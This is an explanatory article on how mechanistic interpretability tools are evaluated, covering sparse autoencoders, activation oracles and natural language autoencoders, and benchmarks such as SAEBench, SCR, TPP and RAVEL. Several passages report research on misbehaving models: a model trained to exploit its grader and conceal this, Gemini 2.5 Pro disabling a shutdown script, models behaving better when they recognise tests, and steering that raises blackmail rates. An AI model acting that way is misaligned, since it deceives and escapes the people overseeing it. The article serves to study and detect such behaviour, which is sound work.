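# Downstream-task benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability tools

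## The tools and the three levels of evaluation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Its tools read or change the numbers that a network computes internally. A downstream-task benchmark evaluates such a tool by what it helps a person or program do, such as removing a misleading cue from a classifier, deleting a body of knowledge from a model, steering what the model writes, or uncovering a behaviour that someone has hidden in it. Researchers increasingly relied on these benchmarks between 2024 and 2026. Before then, they had mostly scored tools on how accurately they reproduced a network's internal numbers or how readable their output looked. Many in the field want tools that help find and fix dangerous behaviour in AI systems, but whether a good benchmark score predicts success at this is an open question.

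### What the tools take in and give out

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Reading the numbers one at a time has long looked unpromising because many single neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The tools below all try to get something intelligible from the whole list at once, or to alter it.

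A rhyming couplet can serve as the example for all of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model finished the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Does the activation at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, already encode "rabbit"?

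A **probe** is a small classifier that takes in the activation and outputs a label or a probability. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a prediction. To build one for the couplet, a researcher would collect activations from many line breaks in verse, label each according to whether the next line ends with an animal, and fit the weights to those labels. The researcher therefore has to know beforehand what to look for. High accuracy shows that the information is recoverable from the activation, but not that the model uses it, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting a correlate or even noise. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much better the real probe does.

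The **logit lens** needs no training. A language model multiplies its last layer's activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from a middle layer to rank the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. A high rank for "rabbit" at the line break would suggest that the activation already carries information about that word. But a middle layer may store information in a form that this matrix does not decode well, so a low rank is weak evidence that the information is missing.

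A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) takes in the activation and gives out a short list of active entries from a large dictionary, each with a strength. The entries are called latents. In the basic design an encoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the activation, z holds the strengths of all the latents, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Vz + c. Training minimises

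‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises having too many latents active at once. For *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Earlier work had found the most interpretable latents where only 20 to 200 are active per token. Training requires no labels, but the resulting latents have no names. If one of them fires at the line break, a person or another model has to look at the other texts where it fires and guess that it has to do with rabbits.

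An **activation oracle** is a language model that takes one or more activations and a question in plain English, and answers in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added the activations at those positions after the oracle's second layer, scaled to match the size of the oracle's own activations. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions (such as whether a film review was positive), and requests for the words just before or after the activation. For the couplet, a researcher could ask the oracle which word will end the next line.

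A harder test is whether the oracle can recover information that appears nowhere in the text. In a game called Taboo, developers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads model internals. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even without good grounds. Barez and colleagues also worry that tools of this kind may infer the original text and then answer from it, as any reader could.

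A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) takes in an activation and produces a few short paragraphs describing it, without being asked a question. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together and rewarded descriptions that allowed a close reconstruction. At the couplet's line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also mentioned lines of verse and a heading that were not in the prompt. Such confabulation is common, so the developers read the descriptions for recurring themes and distrust the particulars. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, which is too long for the tool to be applied to everything a model reads and writes.

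**Steering** changes the text a model writes by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. The direction is usually the average activation on examples of one behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite, multiplied by a chosen strength. A probe's weights or a latent's decoder column can also supply the direction. For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference at the line break. At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time and some of the verse was odd, but it is better evidence than the description alone that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the line.

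### Scores that need no task

Before the downstream benchmarks, developers usually reported three things about a new SAE. The first was reconstruction error, the average squared distance between an activation and its rebuilt copy. A common variant divides this error by the variance of the activations and subtracts the result from one, so a perfect copy scores 1 and always guessing the average activation scores 0. This score also works for NLAs, and those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8.

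Another variant, loss recovered, measures how much the imperfections in the reconstruction worsen the model's next-token predictions. The researcher replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and measures the prediction loss. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when zeros replace the activation, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is then (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%, which means the reconstruction avoids 95% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the activation.

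Sparsity is the average number of latents active on a token. Developers plot it against reconstruction because activations are easier to reconstruct from more latents. Scoring well on both does not guarantee that the latents are interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time, by giving every activation its own latent, which would explain none of them. A similar problem occurred in practice in some early NLA runs, where reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions decayed into garbled text.

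The automated interpretability score is meant to measure readability directly, at a scale no group of people could manage. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran an SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave a language model 40 excerpts with the relevant tokens marked, and the model wrote a short description. For example, one latent fired on phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as marking movement or change, often a return. A language model then used the description to pick out which excerpts in a fresh set the latent fires on, and its accuracy was the score. They put the cost of describing a million latents at about $200.

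This last step has several versions. In the one just described, called detection, the model judges whole excerpts. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are marked, so a description that names the right word but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. In the oldest version, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, the model predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and the predictions are correlated with the actual activations.

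All of them grade a latent and its description together, so a low score may come from a muddled latent or from a poor description of a clear one. Some latents also activate on text with no clear pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words related to reputation, an effect that is easier to describe than the text that triggers it. For such cases, they proposed a separate score based on what happens when a researcher activates the latent.

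### Three levels of evaluation

The standard vocabulary for sorting these tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which predates most of the tools. The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, *to a human*. It sorts evaluations by how much they involve humans and how closely their tasks match the real one.

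In **application-grounded** evaluation, experts do their actual work with the explanation in hand, and the researcher measures whether they do it better, for instance whether doctors make better diagnoses. An experiment on a simpler or partial version of the task still counts if the participants are domain experts. The natural baseline is explanations written by other people. This kind of evidence is the slowest and most expensive to gather, because experts' time is scarce and the experiments are hard to design well. But it tests the tool on its intended use, so a good result is strong evidence that the tool helps with that task.

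**Human-grounded** evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants, who cost less and are easier to find than specialists, might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. The results support claims about the general quality of explanations, such as which kinds people can follow under time pressure, but leave open whether the explanations would help in a particular job. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the field where it would be used, and vice versa, which complicates both kinds of human study.

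In **functionally grounded** evaluation, the researcher measures a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without any human experiment. This takes few resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it suitable for immature methods, for cases where experiments on people would be unethical, and above all for proxies that human studies had already validated. The researcher can conclude that a method does better on the proxy, but needs separate evidence that it is useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed which proxies suit which applications among the field's open problems.

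An SAE's reconstruction score is functionally grounded, and so is the automated interpretability score, though less obviously. Predicting where a latent fires from its description is very close to the prediction exercise that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for human participants, except that a language model makes the predictions.

It is less obvious which level the downstream tasks belong on. One test in *SAEBench* starts from a classifier that has learned to recognise a person's profession partly from gender. The program switches off a few SAE latents associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then does on profession alone. Under the 2017 definition, this test belongs on the same level as reconstruction error, because a script runs all of it and nobody reads an explanation. That is true even though real classifiers do rely on misleading cues, and removing them is worth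 doing.

The same goes for an automated audit, even a realistic one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a set of tools including an NLA and told it to find the root cause of the misbehaviour. A third model graded its reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand to tune the grading instructions, but no person used the NLA to do the audit. If professional auditors had done the same audit instead of Sonnet, it would have counted as application-grounded, even though the problem was artificial, because experts doing a partial task qualify.

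Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, describes how the company tests whether new models behave safely before releasing them. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used NLAs to investigate why an early version had answered an English message in Russian. The NLAs' descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before any plausible clue in the message. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language, and they later found such examples. They were using the tool in their actual work, but no second team worked on the same problem without it, so we don't know how much longer the search would have taken without NLAs, or whether it would have failed.

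How much the missing experts matter probably depends on the task. When the aim is a classifier that ignores gender, testing the classifier comes close to measuring success directly, and a human reader would add little. An audit, by contrast, ends in a judgement about what to believe. NLA descriptions mix true statements with invented ones, and an experienced auditor may discount the inventions better than an agent does, or may be more easily taken in by fluent prose. Agents may also end up doing much of this work in practice. An agent would then be the real user, and the 2017 definition would be wrong to require humans. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested settling such questions with data from a large table of real tasks against methods, in which each cell records how well the method served the people doing the task. They expected this to be expensive, since every cell requires a test in a real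 application.

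## Why researchers began to judge the tools by tasks

### Early tests on image classifiers

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, some researchers were already judging explanation tools by tasks, mostly on image classifiers. They gave a network a known fault and checked whether a tool helped people find it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagined an engineer who has to approve a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image. To test whether an explanation tool would alert her, they trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added a misleading cue, either a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its prediction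 to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time.

They tried tools that highlight the pixels behind a prediction, tools that measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and tools that list the most influential training images. They compared the explanations that faulty and sound networks produced for ordinary images without the cue, because the engineer would have only such images. No tool's explanations reliably differed between the two kinds of network. They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When participants, like the engineer, had not been told to look for a cue, they could not detect the fault with any of the tools. When they were warned about possible cues, only the concept-based tool helped, and only for visible cues.

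Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of experiment into a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans, hidden rules that each tie a trigger to a wrong answer, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One trojan trained the network to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada", and others used a pasted smiley or a wood-grain style across the whole image as the trigger. Finding the triggers resembles finding a real fault that no test set contains, except that the researchers already knew the right answers.

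The researchers first tested 16 pixel-highlighting tools on images that already contained a trigger, which gave the tools an advantage. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes. The researchers then tested nine tools that construct images to provoke the wrong answer, and so need no example of the trigger. A thousand people looked at these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best tools, people picked correctly less than 50% of the time on average, and no tool worked for the style triggers. An image-matching model used in place of the human judges did worse than they did.

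Casper and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from a failure on 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey. They also noted that planted rules tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find. Both experiments used older tools on image networks, so they are weak evidence about SAEs. However, auditing games for language models use the same basic design, with a planted behaviour instead of a trojan.

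### Evidence against the older scores

SAE developers, meanwhile, mostly went on reporting reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability. Two papers from 2025 gave them reason to doubt all three.

One way to check a score is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 sampled latents and graded the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

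Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's usual input vector with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred, and the score fell to near chance. This helps explain the main result, because a random network still responds to the same token fairly consistently. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a word such as "Tuesday", and a language model can describe that latent correctly. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while latents from later layers of the trained models fired on a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not capture this difference, because a description can fit a latent perfectly even when the latent reflects nothing the model has learned.

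Several reconstruction scores were also similar for trained and random networks. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because random networks predict text badly with or without an SAE. An earlier experiment on one-layer models, however, had found that the interpretability score differed clearly between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the scores but also reporting them for a random network as a baseline.

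In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SAEs that score better on the older metrics also do better at anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. One design was ReLU, the basic one from the previous section. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, and BatchTopK applies that limit on average across many tokens. Matryoshka adds a hierarchy to BatchTopK so that the dictionary learns broad and narrow concepts together. The other three were Gated, JumpReLU and P-annealing. The table gives the results for the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B.

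| Measure | What it tests | Which designs gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | BatchTopK best and ReLU worst with under 100 active latents; Matryoshka behind TopK |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts where a latent fires | No clear winner; larger dictionaries generally do better in every design |
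| Sparse probing | Whether one latent is enough to detect a known concept | Matryoshka best at usual sparsity, ReLU best overall with over 200 active latents; small differences |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept has unexplained gaps | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
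| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes a misleading cue | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one concept's latents spares other concepts | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes biology knowledge and little else | ReLU comparable to the newer designs |

A developer who judged by reconstruction and sparsity alone would have passed over Matryoshka, which did best on five of the eight measures when 40 to 200 latents were active. The same conflict appeared when Karvonen and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries. Reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design (though only slightly in Matryoshka), and most designs also got worse at removing a misleading cue.

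Absorption suggests how this can happen. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" would need to activate both whenever a pig came up. It can activate just one if the "pig" latent covers both meanings, but the "mammal" latent then represents "mammals except pigs". The sparsity score improves, but anyone who relies on the "mammal" latent will miss pigs. Karvonen and colleagues think that larger dictionaries split concepts in similar ways, and that Matryoshka's hierarchy reduces the problem.

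These results are good evidence that the older scores predict the newer ones poorly. They are weaker evidence about practical usefulness, because several of the newer measures are also proxies. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. Unlearning is closer to a practical task, and the old ReLU design performed competitively on it, although Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests. Matryoshka's advantage in removing misleading cues did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the relevant concepts poorly. On several of the tasks, methods that use no SAE beat every SAE.

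### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by the older scores. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team called this a tactical error. It could reduce reconstruction error but did not know how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admitted to having learned little in the first half of that year. The team made progress when it tried SAEs on tasks. They were good at finding things researchers had not expected, but worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a known concept. The team then cut back its SAE research, gave up its earlier goal of reverse-engineering whole networks, and proposed a different way to run a project.

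The researcher starts with a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star. Reaching it should help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, turn out well. One such goal is to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, since safety tests reveal little about models that do this. Nobody can work on this goal directly, because the models that matter most do not exist yet.

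The researcher therefore picks a **proxy task** that can be measured on today's models and tracks the goal. The team judges the task by whether success would convince the researcher that the goal had come closer. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error doesn't meet this criterion, in the team's view, because it serves no clear goal. Suppressing a current model's recognition that it is being tested does. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown 0% misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

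The next step is to try the simplest methods that might work: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering. Lindsey's team got its best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. A simple method also worked for Nanda's team, which studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. In its written reasoning, the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown did, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

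Researchers should build a more complicated method only if the standard ones fail. They then work out why those fail, design an improvement and compare it with the standard methods on the same task. The team has no objection to complex methods that perform better in such a comparison, and would welcome that result from full reverse-engineering.

For projects that begin with curiosity instead of a goal, the team suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the discovery. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, but the prediction should be about the model's behaviour. For example, if a researcher believes a latent represents the model's recognition that it is being tested, the text that activates the latent is weaker evidence than showing that steering with a direction built from test-related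 prompts makes the model blackmail people more often.

### Objections and replies

Researchers who focus on a proxy task may solve it without solving the underlying problem, as Goodhart's law predicts. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The Sonnet result carries a similar risk, since the subtracted direction might contain something besides test recognition, and removing that could itself have caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check.

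Its general remedy is for researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, try their methods on different data, and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) supports the new direction but considers this remedy more a good habit than a solution. A proxy can drift from the goal unnoticed, and the team gives no method for detecting this before months of work are wasted. Amer calls undetected drift the central open problem in the framework.

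One commenter on the post thought that artificial model organisms would often make better proxies than today's ordinary models. A current model may reveal a secret if the researcher starts its answer with "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. A more capable model will probably recognise the trick, so the commenter suggested teaching a model about it now and testing whether it still works. A co-author of the post agreed that this could answer a narrow question, but preferred real models where possible and doubted that broader findings from an artificial one would generalise. Drift is a good reason to check a proxy task in such ways, but not to go back to reconstruction error, which is also a proxy and is even less closely tied to any goal.

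In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger Yogesh worries more about what happens to understanding. Yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a chosen metric. Working with activations takes more work than prompting, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with prompting on the metric. Researchers then keep whatever beats the baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. Yogesh gives the example of the natural language autoencoder. It offers little understanding because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and it may also fail as a safety monitor because its descriptions are sometimes made up. Yogesh wants researchers to commit to one scoreboard.

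Nanda's team had already argued that a task can test understanding. Researchers who claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests can remove the direction and see whether the model complies. Auditing games, in which researchers plant a goal in a model, work in a similar way. The team also thinks that beating a baseline matters less for explanations than for methods, which partly answers the objection. But it expects most safety-relevant contributions from work on today's models to be methods, so most projects would still face the pressure that Yogesh describes.

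Others object that nobody can predict which tasks basic science will end up helping with. Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses the example of Galileo. Venetian senators doubled his salary for a telescope that could spot distant ships, but he had no practical reason to point it at the sky, where he discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader replied that Galileo was not acting on a whim, because he had long been working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The example still supports research with no practical use in view, but Galileo did have a question that his observations could help settle.

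Rohin Shah answered Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. In the appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and wants part of the field to pursue it. The team argues that researchers probably do too much of this work because they enjoy it, but admits that the right balance is hard to judge. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number of people working full-time on the pragmatic approach at only 30 to 60. Lindsey's work also fits poorly with a strict version of the proposal. The Sonnet experiment began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and Lindsey finds tasks helpful for confirming a result but not for reaching it. The team attributes this success partly to unusually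 good research taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older ambition of fully understanding networks. Gao argues that full understanding could let researchers answer questions that they cannot answer from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming, and is more likely to carry over to future systems. Gao agrees that research needs feedback but would get it from stricter tests of the explanations themselves. In one, researchers replace a model's activations with those that their explanations predict and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

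A commenter doubted that the goal is attainable, since models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Gao concedes that it may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. Nanda's team would also support the attempt, provided that its results help with tasks. Gao, by contrast, would accept a sufficiently faithful explanation as progress before anyone had found a use for it.

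## Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

Suppose a program has to sort short biographies into professors and nurses, and in its training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It can get a perfect training score by learning gender alone. Most remedies need extra labelled examples that break this pattern, such as male nurses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for a remedy that works without them, because AI developers may face the same problem and have no such examples. For example, if human raters approved of every good answer in the training data and no bad ones, developers could not tell from the data whether a model had learned to give good answers or to win approval.

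### SHIFT: a person chooses the latents

Marks and colleagues called their method SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to tell men from women.

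Next, they estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to the classifier's decisions on the training data, and kept the 67 that mattered most. For each latent, they read the passages where it fired most strongly and checked which words it made the model more or less likely to predict. They judged that 55 of the 67 were irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set all 55 to zero and ran the classifier again on the balanced set. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the share of predictions that matched gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender. After further training on the original biased data, the edited classifier reached 93.1% on profession, about the same as one trained on balanced data (93.0%).

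The researchers also tried choosing 55 latents automatically, using the balanced set's gender labels to find those with the most influence on gender. Overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the latents chosen by hand. They gave up on a version of SHIFT that used single neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

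### SCR: a program chooses the latents

Reading dozens of latents by hand takes too long when comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic score, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). They first replaced the human with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each influential latent related to gender and to profession. Its ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers'.

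They then found a cheaper substitute, which needs no judge. The program trains a second probe to recognise gender, and gives each latent the score

(d · p)(ā₁ − ā₀)

Here d is the latent's decoder column, p holds the gender probe's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the latent's average activations on biographies of the two genders. A latent scores high, in either direction, if it pushes the probe towards one answer and activates more on one gender's biographies. The program sets the N highest-scoring latents to zero. SCR scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, and *SAEBench* uses the unfiltered version.

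The program then measures how much of the lost accuracy the edit restores:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_clean − A_base)

All three accuracies come from balanced data. A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the wanted label, A_abl is its accuracy after setting the latents to zero, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted label. If the biased classifier gets 0.65, the edited one 0.80 and the clean probe 0.95, the score is (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.50, so the edit closes half the gap between the biased classifier and the clean probe. By the same formula, the hand-made edit of Marks and colleagues would score about 0.86 before retraining.

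The "wanted" label is sometimes gender rather than profession. Half of the balanced set consists of male nurses and female professors, and any answer about one of them is right for one label and wrong for the other. A classifier trained on the biased data can therefore average at most 75% across the two labels, and a gain on one comes with a loss on the other. In Pythia-70M, the classifier relied mostly on gender, as in the original experiment. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, it relied mostly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) give their rule for such cases in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They remove gender latents if the classifier starts out less accurate on profession, and profession latents otherwise.

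In one case Karvonen and colleagues reported for Gemma-2-2B, the edit raised the classifier's accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered its accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. The edit is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but nobody who wanted a profession classifier would make it.

### Many classes, and facts about cities

SCR needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to any collection of texts sorted into several classes. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues used five professions and five categories of product review. For each class, the program trains a probe, finds the latents that contribute most to it, sets them to zero, and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is

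TPP = (average loss for the targeted class) − (average loss for the other classes)

Suppose removing the "dentist" latents lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 0.30 and the accuracy of the probes for accountants, architects, attorneys and filmmakers by 0.02 on average. The score for dentists is then 0.28, and the final score is the average over all the classes. The published formula uses changes in accuracy instead of losses, which reverses the sign, and the 2024 version used maxima where *SAEBench* uses averages. A low score can mean that the chosen latents missed much of the concept or that removing them damaged other concepts too.

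Both tests measure how an edit affects a probe, whereas *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how an edit affects what the language model writes. It tests whether a method can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others, as in the earlier example of moving Paris to Japan while its language stays French.

In the *SAEBench* version, the program encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE. It learns from 7,000 training examples which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, rebuilds the activation for Paris from the mixture, and puts it back into the model, which then continues. The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and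 gender of Nobel laureates.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained a method that learns its own directions for each attribute instead of using an SAE's dictionary. It scored 0.87, which they treat as the target. A method of this kind also did best of the five families that Huang and colleagues compared on Llama2-7B in the original paper. These methods have an advantage because they train on the attributes in the test, whereas an SAE's dictionary is fixed before anyone chooses those attributes.

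### How far to trust a difference in scores

A developer who runs these tests has to choose a dictionary size, a sparsity and a number of latents to remove, and all three affect the result. Most designs get worse at SCR as their dictionaries grow. This could be because removing 20 latents takes away a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline persisted in most designs when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number removed from 5 to 500. SCR and TPP scores also fell with dictionary size in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with dictionaries of up to a million latents.

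The best sparsity depends on the test. SCR scores tend to be highest with a moderate number of active latents per token, while TPP and RAVEL scores were highest above 400, well outside the usual range. *SAEBench* reports SCR and TPP mainly for 20 removed latents, because a person could inspect that many. The ranking of designs stays much the same between 5 and 50 removed latents but no longer holds at 500.

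*Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR as evidence for a new way of training SAEs. The new method scored higher than standard training at every sparsity on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it scored higher only above about 110 active latents. Up to that point, standard training was slightly ahead.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit by one of *SAEBench*'s co-authors, raises more basic doubts. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Chanin then used the spread of results to calculate how large the gap between two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

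| Test | Latents removed | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, final score | chosen by training | 0.706 | 0.004 |

On TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs' scores would have to differ by almost as much as the average score to be distinguishable. RAVEL's final score is far steadier and was one of the few measures that could separate four closely related Matryoshka SAEs. On SCR with 5 or 10 latents, a different one of the four scored best with each of three training seeds.

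Averaging repeated tests would reduce the noise, but Chanin also found signs that SCR and TPP measure the wrong thing. With 500 latents removed, scores on both fell as training went on, so SAEs scored worse with more training. SCR scores fell for two of four SAEs even with 10 latents removed. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, to check how well each SAE recovered them. When many latents were removed, SAEs that recovered the directions better tended to have lower SCR scores. Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Chanin could not run the check on artificial activations for RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

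Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same warning sign in 2024 and found that scores rose on average during training. However, their SAEs trained on 200 million tokens, while Chanin's main set trained on 1.5 billion. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs on SCR by 30–40%, which is probably too large a margin to be noise. But if SCR can fall while an SAE improves, even a large lead is uncertain evidence of a better SAE.

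SCR and TPP can also disagree, although both are supposed to show whether an SAE isolates concepts. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained models for five generations on their own output and checked whether SAEs remained useful. In Pythia-160M, SCR indicated damage relative to models trained on real text for most of the latent counts removed, while TPP showed almost no damage or a slight improvement.

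### What the automatic version leaves out

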